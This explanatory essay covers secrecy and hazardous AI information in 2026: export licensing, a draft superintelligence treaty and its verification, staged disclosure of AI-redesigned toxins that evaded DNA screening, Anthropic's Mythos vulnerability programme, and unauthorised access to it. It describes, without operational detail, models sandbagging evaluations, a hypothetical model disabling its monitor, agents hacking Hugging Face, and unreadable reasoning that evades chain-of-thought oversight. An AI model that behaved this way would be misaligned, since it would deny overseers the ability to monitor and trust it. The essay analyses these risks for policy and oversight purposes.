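The US government restricted AI in several ways in 2026, mostly by controlling access to models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even someone inside the United States. Mondaq's *License To Model* says that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and that the department acted on reports that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for all users and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

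Such controls can also affect research. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that testing whether an unreleased model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks may reveal controlled information to the tester. If the tester is foreign, the company may need an export licence even though it has sent nothing abroad.

Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* explains that American export controls exempt basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, under a policy that dates from the Reagan administration. Researchers lose the exemption if they agree to keep their results secret. A university team could therefore publish the text-ordering method without a licence, while a company that kept it secret might need one to share it with a foreign engineer, depending on the technology and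 the engineer's nationality. The article describes signs that the government may narrow the exemption, particularly for work with Chinese institutions.

In June, government officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A government can do this without going to court because the rule against prior restraint protects private speakers, not government agencies. The public lost a source of information about dangerous models that was independent of the companies selling them.

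By October the Trump administration had a system that worked much like licensing for new models. But it had not published the rules, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, so outsiders couldn't tell which models the system covered.

Earlier laws in Europe and China also distinguish between research and what people do with it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research. In 2020, while an American buyer was negotiating for TikTok, China added content-recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence.

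### A treaty against superintelligence

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would go much further than any of these measures. It would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades.

As part of the plan, the draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, the arithmetic steps that a computer performs. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval, and smaller ones would not be supervised. Inspectors would monitor every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Those 16 processors would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform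 10^24.

If research continued, however, better algorithms would soon get around this limit. The draft assumes that the roughly threefold yearly gain in efficiency mentioned earlier would continue. Since

3^4.2 ≈ 100,

a run of 10^22 operations could achieve in a little over four years what takes 10^24 today. Anyone with 16 processors could then produce in a week, without supervision, a model as capable as the largest that the treaty allows now. A single discovery can also bring a sudden jump. The transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, which is around two years of progress at the usual rate. A completely different approach to AI might need far less computing than today's methods.

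The four-year figure is probably too short for someone with only 16 processors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites evidence that the benefit of several of the most important improvements depends on the size of the training run. Improvements that mainly help the largest runs would do little for a small cluster.

The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computing it needs
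- ways to train a model across many scattered sites, or otherwise evade the limits
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- more powerful or efficient chip designs

Chips are on the list partly because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. That boundary would be hard to draw, because a hospital team training a model to read medical notes might discover the text-ordering method, which would work just as well for a general chatbot. The draft would require each country to provide a secure way to report and contain such accidental discoveries.

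An international technical body would decide which restricted research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. In an emergency, its director could extend the restrictions immediately, but only for 30 days. After that, the change would need approval from an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. Council decisions would require consensus, so either country could let an emergency ban lapse. Other countries would have to follow these decisions but would have no vote unless the council admitted them.

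The technical body would also keep a list of approved training techniques. Training runs of more than 10^22 operations could use only those techniques and would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Each country would punish its own violators. If sanctions and diplomacy failed to stop a forbidden project, any member could take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres.

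The draft acknowledges that there is no political will for such a treaty. The treaty would also conflict with American law on publication, because a treaty cannot override constitutional rights. A ban on running certain training experiments would be easier to defend in court than the draft's ban on publishing or teaching the methods, since running an experiment is mostly conduct rather than speech.

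### Checking for banned research

Neither country would trust the other to obey. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, published in June 2026, lists 28 ways of checking compliance. Some apply to known organisations, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and others are for finding secret projects.

Pre-publication review would catch banned results before they spread. If the hospital team submitted its paper, a reviewer would notice that the method made training cheaper for any model and could block publication. This works for people who didn't realise their result was dangerous or who would rather obey the law, but it misses anyone who keeps the result private, as a company or government that wanted to use it would do anyway. Researchers would also have to stop sharing unfinished code publicly, because it could reveal the result before anyone wrote a paper.

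Researchers could also register their plans in advance. This would let reviewers stop some banned work before it produced anything, but how much they stopped would depend on how well they could predict what a project would find. Registration would make it harder for violators to claim ignorance, since they would have had to conceal the project.

Inspectors can look for the effects of cheating by testing models for unexplained gains. If computing and research have both stopped advancing, models should stop improving too. If a company's new model scored 70% on a difficult test where its permitted training should have produced about 50%, inspectors would have good reason to look for a forbidden technique.

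It is hard to know whether 50% was the right expectation, because nobody can predict a model's abilities accurately from its training. A better prompt can also raise a score without any change to the model, and a model might recognise the test and deliberately do badly. The verification paper therefore recommends treating the results of such tests only as a reason to investigate further. The tests also can't detect a model that its developers hide from inspectors.

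Inspectors could learn more from the code for large training runs. A group might discover a better method on a few hidden processors, but it would eventually want to use the method on a large cluster. If inspectors monitor that cluster, they can catch the group by checking the code for unfamiliar techniques. This doesn't work if the group has a large data centre of its own that nobody has found.

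The other main methods have similar gaps:

| Method | What it can detect | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that review a company's code | Experiments with new training methods | Code that staff keep elsewhere or disguise to fool the reviewer |
| Monitoring how people use AI models | Use of a model to plan or program banned experiments | Disguised requests, and models on hidden chips |
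| Signed declarations from several employees | Violations that honest or nervous staff know about | A determined group that is willing to lie |
| Interviews with researchers | Suspicious gaps in someone's account of their work | Skilled liars, and researchers nobody knows about |
| Intelligence gathering | Chip rentals, recruitment and communications | A few people with a few processors |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | Projects of any size in which someone objects | Small, loyal teams |

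Whistleblowers may be the best way to find a secret project, because they can report it even if inspectors don't know where to look. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes between 10% and 30% of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could add asylum for the whistleblower's family.

Governments would also have relatively few researchers to watch. The draft treaty estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. The verification paper suggests that tens of thousands of people might be able to contribute to frontier research. Governments could pay some of them to do other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre founded in 1994 kept former nuclear weapons scientists employed on peaceful work.

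This advantage will disappear if AI systems take over the research. A secret project today needs both experts and computers, and any of the experts might reveal it. If the project could run a thousand copies of an AI researcher, it would need only the computers and a handful of people. The copies would also be much harder to find than human researchers.

Even a ban that some people evade could slow progress a great deal. The verification paper guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, a cut to 10% would stretch the four years in the earlier calculation to about 42. But progress would probably slow by less, because the researchers who remained would pursue the most promising ideas first. The paper also acknowledges that the 10% figure is speculative.

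### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Supporters of research bans often cite nuclear weapons as a success. Only nine countries have them, and Mark and Scher know of no widely publicised case of a terrorist group acquiring one. But most of this success isn't due to secrecy. The basic physics was public before the Second World War, and newspapers printed an account of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but readers still couldn't build one without plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

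Nuclear material is scarce and hard to make, and it can be counted. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and tracks nuclear material with seals, inspectors and more than 1,400 cameras. Improving a bomb's design can't reduce the plutonium it needs to a few grams.

AI has no known comparable minimum. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability, and many of the important ones are already in published papers. Companies and universities everywhere own computers that can run useful experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* reports that researchers developed about half of the innovations in two recent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 processors. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices. According to the paper, there is no known way to find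 every such cluster.

Defenders of a ban reply that small experiments are not enough to advance the frontier, because many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one and so must be tested with far more computing power. The chips this requires are easier to track than ideas. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only one company makes the machines needed to print them.

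This reply is right about the largest training runs, but smaller runs that still exceed the draft treaty's limit might go undetected. The treaty says that data centres with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies can probably find those with 10,000, but that it is unclear whether they can find those with 1,000. At the speed the treaty assumes, 1,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations, its limit, in about 12 days. They would have cost around $31 million in 2025, which many companies and nearly all governments can afford. A hidden cluster of that size could exceed the limit many times over in a year, although it would need more than three years to perform 10^26 operations.

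For now, chips are a reasonable counterpart to plutonium, and algorithms are more like nuclear physics. Countries controlled nuclear weapons mainly by controlling the material, after the physics had spread. In AI, limited access to chips becomes less of an obstacle as algorithms improve. This is the best argument for restricting research on algorithms, and also a reason to restrict chips first, while they still matter.

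### What a list of banned topics gives away

A law has to state what it forbids, but a precise list of forbidden research also reveals which ideas are valuable. If a government banned experiments on the order of training text, every laboratory outside its control would know to try them. The ban would be a much clearer hint than the missing fission articles that Flyorov noticed.

A vaguer ban reveals less. A foreign laboratory would learn nothing from a ban on "research that advances toward superintelligence", but researchers at home wouldn't know whether their own work was legal. Many would avoid harmless projects to be safe. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that ordinary people can't understand. These problems were smaller under the Atomic Energy Act, because everybody already knew that bomb designs were valuable and few scientists worked on them by accident. The corresponding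 category in AI, better ways to train models, includes much of the field's ordinary work.

The draft treaty's list of approved techniques avoids part of the problem because it names only methods that the authorities consider acceptable. Larger training runs can't use a new technique until the authorities approve it. But the list doesn't apply to small experiments, where many discoveries begin, and it would delay harmless improvements along with dangerous ones.

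Research on how to enforce a ban can help people break it. For example, anyone who reads the verification paper learns which clusters are too small to find. Its author, Aaron Scher, acknowledges this risk but thinks it is small compared with the benefit of having detailed proposals to discuss.

Governments could publish only the broad categories and keep the detailed list secret, telling researchers to ask if they are unsure. But asking requires a researcher to describe her idea to an official, who then knows it too. If the official tells her she must stop, she also learns that her idea is probably good.

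## Letting in the people who must know

Nearly everyone who could reduce the danger from a piece of information has to learn it first. An official has to learn a researcher's idea before telling her whether it is legal. An evaluator can't test whether a chatbot helps people make a toxin without knowing what good advice would look like, and a programmer can't fix a flaw that nobody will describe to her. Telling these people makes the public safer, but it also increases the number of people who could leak the information.

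The first difficulty is choosing whom to tell, because a researcher may have to reveal her idea before she knows whether someone can help. Suppose the researcher with the text-ordering method wants to know whether publishing it would be dangerous. If she asks an expert only whether it would matter if somebody cut training costs by two thirds, the expert will say yes, which she already knew. To find out whether rivals are close to her method, she has to mention that it concerns the order of the text, which gives most of the secret to someone who may turn out to be no help.

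### Telling a few people at a time

The AI researcher Andrew Critch suggested in a 2017 podcast treating a possibly dangerous idea like new software, which companies often release to a few users first in case it crashes. The discoverer would tell three trusted people who reason well about catastrophes and ask them what the idea could lead to and who should hear it next. They would think about it for a few days, then tell a slightly larger group, and keep widening the group until they found that the idea was harmless or worked out what to do about it.

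Once a discoverer has told three people about an idea, nobody can withdraw it the way a company can withdraw a faulty update. Those first three may also give the least useful opinions, because people tend to confide in those who think as they do. If all three share the discoverer's blind spot, four people will support the idea by the time the next group hears it, even though it has had no additional scrutiny.

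As a biosecurity measure, companies that make DNA to order use software to check for dangerous sequences. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that the software no longer recognised it. They had tested this only on computers, but the people who ran the software needed to know, so a team led by Microsoft told them.

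In a Microsoft Research podcast, Horvitz described the order in which he and Wittmann told people about the problem. They approached two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Twist's chief executive put them in touch with the head of its biosecurity programme. When the redesigned sequences passed the checks at both companies, Horvitz and Wittmann quietly showed a paper on the problem to a few trusted contacts, including some in government. They also gathered a larger team to work on a fix.

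One member of that team, Jacob Beal, worked for a company that makes screening software. According to Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project*, he asked whom they could safely tell. The team decided that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include.

This rule is sensible because telling such a person adds little to what they could do anyway. However, they might never have thought of trying the experiment, and the rule selects people for skill rather than trustworthiness. It also doesn't help with officials, who may need to know about the weakness to write a regulation but couldn't repeat the experiment in a year.

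The team worked in confidence for ten months and delayed public disclosure until DNA companies had widely adopted the fix. A preprint followed in December 2024 and an article in *Science* in October 2025. The delay protected the public from anyone who would have copied the method, but it also left DNA companies outside the group unaware of the flaw in their checks until someone in the group told them.

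### Leaving the details with an intermediary

The team then had to decide how much to publish. In Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz describes consulting government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could repeat the work, and others wanted to withhold more.

Microsoft's team chose an intermediary, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. The team sorted its data and code into tiers by how dangerous they were. A scientist who wants the sensitive material tells IBBIS who she is, where she works and what she intends to do with it. If a committee of experts approves her request, she signs an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. The rules allow material to be released once the risk has fallen, and let another organisation take over if IBBIS closes.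 The team gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running indefinitely.

The journals that considered withholding the bird flu mutations in 2011 had no such system. Even with one, readers can't check the work without permission, and a scientist who asks for it has to reveal her own plans to the committee, which is awkward if those plans are sensitive too. A permanent archive of dangerous material also has to be protected indefinitely.

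IBBIS's technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, co-wrote the paper. This makes IBBIS less independent of the people whose work it guards, but it also means that someone at IBBIS already knew the secret. Using an entirely independent intermediary would have meant telling more people.

### Testing something harmless instead

Evaluators can avoid handling some of the dangerous information by using a harmless proxy task, but they don't learn how far the result applies to the dangerous task.

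Suppose that making a weapon takes six steps, and that a beginner has a 10% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, one beginner in a million will complete all six. A proxy test of one step shows that a chatbot raises the chance of success from 10% to 30%. If the chatbot helps only with that step, three beginners in a million will now succeed. If it helps as much with every step, the chance of completing all six is

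0.3^6 ≈ 0.00073,

or about 730 in a million. These numbers are invented, but a test of one step can't distinguish between a threefold increase in risk and a more than 700-fold one. Evaluators could test the other steps as well, unless some of them have no harmless equivalent.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several sources of this uncertainty. The law limits more realistic studies, and relevant data is often classified, particularly data on how governments use AI. Some evaluators report their results in detail, while others withhold them entirely. Evaluators have studied chemical weapons less than biological ones, and most test a single AI tool, though someone trying to make a weapon might combine several.

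Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether such tests overestimate or underestimate the risk. One study found that models without safeguards gave substantial help with proxies for acquiring a biological weapon, while earlier studies found little or no effect. The laboratory trial of summer 2025 was too small to resolve the disagreement. Officials with access to classified data may know more, but they can't show it to the public, so outsiders can't tell whether the missing evidence is reassuring or alarming.

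Companies have had to decide what to release without knowing how large the risk was. In 2025 several, including OpenAI and Anthropic, put extra safeguards on models they released because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help beginners make weapons. OpenAI called this a precaution, since it had no "definitive evidence" that its models could do this.

Such caution is reasonable when the possible harm is so large, but honest scientists bear much of the burden. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's publicly available Fable 5.2 model blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model. Organisations can apply for a less restricted version. Better evidence might show that many of these blocks are unnecessary, or that they are too weak.

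### Splitting a test or hiding the method

Researchers can also divide a test so that no marker sees all of it. Three biologists could each mark a third of a model's answers and so learn only a third of any dangerous advice. As with siloing, somebody still has to design the whole test, and that person knows more than any of the markers.

Dividing the test among markers also keeps each of them from seeing how the answers fit together. Each marker might see only harmless advice, even though the three parts together make a workable plan. Or each might see excellent advice, even though the second part depends on equipment that the first part rules out. To tell whether the parts form a workable plan, someone has to read all the answers, and the organisers then lose much of the protection they wanted.

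Evaluators can also publish a result without the method. Readers learn whether a model passed or failed, but they may doubt the result, and other companies don't learn enough to fix the same weakness in their own models.

Anthropic partly dealt with these doubts in April 2026 by publishing cryptographic hashes for many of the unrepaired software flaws it had found. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text, in this case the details of a flaw. Anyone who later sees the text can repeat the calculation and check that the string matches, but working back from the string to the text is practically impossible. Once programmers have repaired a flaw, Anthropic can publish the details, and readers can confirm that the company had written them by April.

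The hash proves only that the text existed, not that it is correct, so until Anthropic publishes the details, readers have to trust its claim that the flaw is real and serious.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a head start for defenders

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software and working out how to exploit them, found those flaws. Other companies were likely to develop similar models, so on 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave access to organisations that protect important software rather than keeping the model to itself.

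Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the plan and named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source groups. Anyone can read and use open-source software, and volunteers often maintain it.

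By then the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. OpenBSD's maintainers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic described it.

Anthropic's restrictions on access to its Mythos model failed on the first day. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group on a private Discord channel guessed the model's web address and got in through a contractor's systems. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. It reportedly still had access and had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

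Anthropic could eventually shut the group out, but it couldn't take back any flaws the model had already found for them.

The partners found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them. Anthropic said in its May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla had found and repaired 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser.

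Progress was slower in open-source software, where the model had flagged 6,202 possible flaws as serious. Human reviewers examined 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

Finding a software flaw to repair it creates hazardous information. While a report is pending, Anthropic, the software's maintainers and possibly an outside reviewer know a way into the software. Attackers can still exploit the flaw after a patch is released, because they can compare the old and new versions to see what changed, and many users are slow to install updates. Anthropic therefore usually waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details.

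At first the partners' agreements also restricted what they could tell others. Partners had asked for this confidentiality, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. In May Anthropic relaxed the terms so that partners could share their findings with other companies, governments and the public. Strict confidentiality would have made it hard for a partner to warn other users of the same faulty component.

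Anthropic then widened access in stages. In June it admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements first. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among them. In August Anthropic let its enterprise customers scan their own code with a successor, Mythos 5.

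CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes how Anthropic replaced the programme in October with three levels of access. The lowest covers defensive work, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply. The middle level adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and only organisations can apply. The highest is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet the group's members.

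Fable 5.2, released to the public in November, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but blocks requests to write attack code. The restrictions that began with about 50 organisations therefore depend increasingly on how well those blocks work.

In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, its own programme for giving defenders advanced models. In June Anthropic forecast that many companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. If that was right, defenders had 8 to 14 months from the April launch to make their repairs.

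How well they used the time is in dispute. Anthropic's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but these reports came from only 33 organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. Anthropic's own findings brought the total to more than 135,000 flaws, for which developers had released over 9,300 patches, or about 7%, by October.

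*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, harshly criticized the open-source results. It counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger in November, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. The ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in the previous eight weeks. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of Anthropic's 34 published reports, accepted six as minor flaws, and had yet to assess the other nine.

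The ledger undercounts repairs, since VulnCheck itself had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. Attackers were known to have exploited only two of these flaws. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but we would also expect it if defenders had repaired the flaws in time.

The ledger also gives some indication of how quickly other people rediscover flaws. In eight weeks, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck attributes the rise to other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so some of the rise may be bookkeeping. But if even half of it is real, other people found hundreds of the same flaws, and some of them may not have reported what they found.

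Early access seems to have worked best for organisations like Mozilla, which control their own code and can send repairs straight to users. Volunteers who maintain open-source software had less capacity to fix flaws, so giving them more reports didn't protect their users much faster. Anthropic had recognised this by June and said it would shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them.

### What a confidant may pass on

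Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, argues that people who are told a secret should keep it even if they think it harmless. Researchers disagree deeply about how AI becomes dangerous, and the theory closest to the truth probably looks wrong to most of them. If everyone passes on whatever they consider harmless, somebody will eventually spread something dangerous. Researchers who expect this will talk only to people who already agree with them, and nobody will correct their mistakes.

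Ruthenis therefore proposes that researchers shouldn't repeat what others consider hazardous unless they already knew it or later discovered it independently. Without this exception, a stranger could stop you from ever mentioning birds again by telling you that they are a dangerous secret. Under this rule, telling you a secret doesn't make you more likely to spread it, so people can consult you fairly safely. Ruthenis admits that some risk remains. You might use the secret in your own work, or it might steer you towards research that leads you to "discover" it.

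One reader objected that the rule seemed to give the most cautious person a veto. Suppose Alice tells you about her research, which she considers safe, but Bob thinks it is dangerous. If Bob can stop you from discussing it, the rule has the same drawback as requiring everyone to agree before publication. Ruthenis replied that Bob can't, because only the person who told you a secret can require you to keep it.

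That answers most of the objection, but an overcautious person can still silence everyone she tells. If she mentions a promising idea to ten colleagues, all ten must keep quiet until they would have thought of it themselves. Another reader suggested making this time limit explicit, so that someone who would have found the idea in a week has to keep quiet for only a week.

But nobody knows when they would have found an idea on their own. Once people have heard it, it often seems obvious, as natural selection did to Huxley, so they will probably guess too early a date. Agreeing on terms beforehand is simpler. The researcher with the text-ordering method could tell a colleague that she has a result about training costs and wants him to keep it secret for six months. He could then refuse to hear it, or ask her to name a third person he can talk to about whether the secrecy is justified.

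### Newcomers who can't check the reasons

People who aren't told a secret may still have to act on conclusions drawn from it. Some biosecurity researchers in the effective altruism movement have complained about this. Senior researchers disagree about which subjects are too dangerous to discuss, but they can't fully explain a particular judgement to a newcomer without discussing the subject. Newcomers therefore learn which conclusions their seniors accept, but not how to reach or challenge them.

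One researcher described a "gospel" of a few approved ideas. People kept asking if the researcher planned to work on protective equipment or germ-killing ultraviolet light, although there were many other defences to explore. Bakerlee and Alexanian have good reasons to steer students towards broad defences like these. But a student who knows only the approved ideas can't judge which one to drop when money is short, or notice that one is missing.

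Secrecy becomes a bigger problem when researchers ask a government for money. Powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a mask or hood, cost at least $500 each. Buying them for 80 million people, about 1% of the world's population, would cost at least $40 billion. They last about five years, so that is at least $8 billion a year, not including storage. An official would reasonably ask why ordinary masks wouldn't do, and a full answer might require describing the kind of pathogen that would defeat them. If the researchers refuse to answer, the official may suspect that there is no good reason. One professor who sympathised with the movement's aims said he couldn't see how its biosecurity researchers expected to solve a problem they couldn't discuss.

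The researcher who collected these complaints suggested a written guide to what is hazardous, a private moderated forum and a hotline for newcomers who are unsure. A caller to the hotline would still have to describe the idea, but telling one trained person is much better than telling the readers of a blog. A forum would let more people challenge a mistaken judgement, but anyone who broke into it would find many dangerous ideas in one place.

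A grant-maker who read the complaints replied that information hazards were only one cause of the secrecy. Funders also stay quiet because writing explanations takes time, or because they worry about public relations and upsetting donors. He thought these obstacles would be easier to overcome. For example, a funder could explain, without describing any pathogen, how it compares ways of maintaining the norm against biological weapons.

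## Outside scrutiny of secret research

A funder may stay quiet about pathogens because it worries about public relations, and an AI company has the same temptation, with far more money at stake. Secrecy that keeps a dangerous finding from attackers also keeps it from people who would object to what the company is doing. Suppose a company learns that its newest model can switch off the software that monitors it. Someone may use the trick against other companies if the details are published, but if the company says nothing, customers and officials won't know that it is running a model it can't reliably monitor.

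Outsiders have reason not to leave this choice entirely to the company. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reported that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said at a briefing that models AI companies have not yet released may not have had much safety testing. He added that the tests companies publish may not reflect how they have used the models.

One possible solution is embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its systems. This lets them learn a secret and tell the public only their conclusions. In the autumn of 2026, companies and evaluators argued about how much evaluators could see and who would decide what the evaluators published.

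### Three motives for secrecy

Suppose the company with the cheaper way of ordering its training text refuses to discuss it, saying only that the method is sensitive. It might say this because it fears the method would help reckless developers build stronger models, or because it wants to keep saving $60 million on each training run while its rivals pay full price. It might also say this because its engineers found that models trained this way are worse at refusing dangerous requests, and it doesn't want its customers to know.

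Companies often have several motives for secrecy at once, and some are respectable. They rarely give embarrassment as a reason. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic said that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing and training.

A company's motive for secrecy affects what it can reasonably withhold, and from whom. The danger of misuse is a good reason to keep the ordering method from almost everyone, but not to hide that the resulting models refuse less reliably. Competition is a reason to keep the method from rivals, but not from an official who will never work for one. Embarrassment justifies at most a short delay, for example to check that an alarming result is correct.

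### Evidence about the motive

The most useful evidence of why a company keeps its research secret is probably whom it is willing to tell. If it fears misuse or competition, it can still show the method to a few people who are unlikely to contribute to either, under contract and on a company laptop. If it refuses even this, or lets them look but not report bad news, it is more likely to be avoiding embarrassment. But evaluators can also leak, so a refusal doesn't prove bad faith.

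Another clue is whether the company mostly withholds unfavourable findings. Suppose an evaluator makes 50 findings, half of them unfavourable, and the company removes five from the report. If it chose them without regard to whether they were favourable, the chance that all five would be unfavourable is

25/50 × 24/49 × 23/48 × 22/47 × 21/46 ≈ 2.5%.

That would be suspicious but not conclusive, because dangerous findings, such as the discovery that a model can explain how to grow a pathogen, tend to be unfavourable anyway. A fair comparison would have to use findings of similar sensitivity, and only someone who had read the missing findings could make it.

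Asking when the secrecy will end also helps outsiders judge it. A company hiding a software flaw until it can fix it should be able to publish soon after the fix, and a trade secret loses its value once rivals have it. Bad news can stay embarrassing for much longer, so secrecy without a review date is more suspicious. The exception is information like virus recipes, which can stay dangerous for decades.

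Finally, outsiders can ask how many employees already have the information. If 200 engineers can read a design, the company can't justify refusing to show it to six evaluators just because six more people would see it. It has to argue that the evaluators are more likely than the engineers to pass it on.

### A design that evaluators need to understand

A model's architecture is its basic design, including how its parts connect and what information passes between them. The same architecture can be a trade secret, a dangerous algorithmic insight, and evidence that evaluators need.

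Since late 2024, many leading models have written out their reasoning before answering. People can read this text, called a chain of thought, to see how a model is approaching a task. OpenAI's researchers read their agents' chains of thought after hundreds of these agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, worked together in July 2026 to hack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that workers at some AI companies discussed efforts that summer to develop models that could reason for longer while writing less down. Such a model might, for example, carry its reasoning from one step to the next as long lists of numbers that people can't read.

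If a design like this makes models more capable, it is very valuable to rivals. It is also hazardous, because rivals who copied it would have more powerful models that were harder to supervise. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used such a technique. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused", but said he was worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

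Evaluators also need to understand the design so they can check a company's safety claims. If the company says it can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, an evaluator has to know how much reasoning the model can do without writing it down.

She probably doesn't need the model's full design for this. She mainly needs to know whether the model can carry information forward in any form other than readable text, and if so how much. She can learn something by giving the model problems and forbidding it to write out its working. If it solves problems that take a skilled person an hour, it can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down. But the model might deliberately do badly, and her test might not include the problems it does best. Knowing the architecture would help her judge how far to trust the result.

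A company could tell the public whether its model has such a hidden channel. Denying it would reveal almost nothing, but confirming it would show rivals that an unreadable design works well enough to use, which is an idea hazard. If every company without such a channel said so, people would assume that the silent companies had one. A company can avoid this by never answering such questions, as Conjecture planned to do when outsiders asked about secret projects, but then outsiders can't tell whether it has something to hide.

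In October, Anthropic gave staff from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to its systems but withheld information about model architectures because it thought this information was especially likely to leak. If Anthropic applies this exclusion strictly, METR will have to rely on tests like the one above, or on Anthropic's word, to judge whether a model has a hidden channel.

An agreement not to build unreadable models would raise the same problem, because companies would have to trust each other to comply unless outsiders could look at their designs. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for such an agreement that summer, and Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, helped write a similar one.

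### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about its architectures to an outside safety researcher. Security staff had asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with that researcher to delete automatically. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source of the leak.

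OpenAI's research leaders defended firing the three researchers in a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described publicly. The leaders denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI was extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

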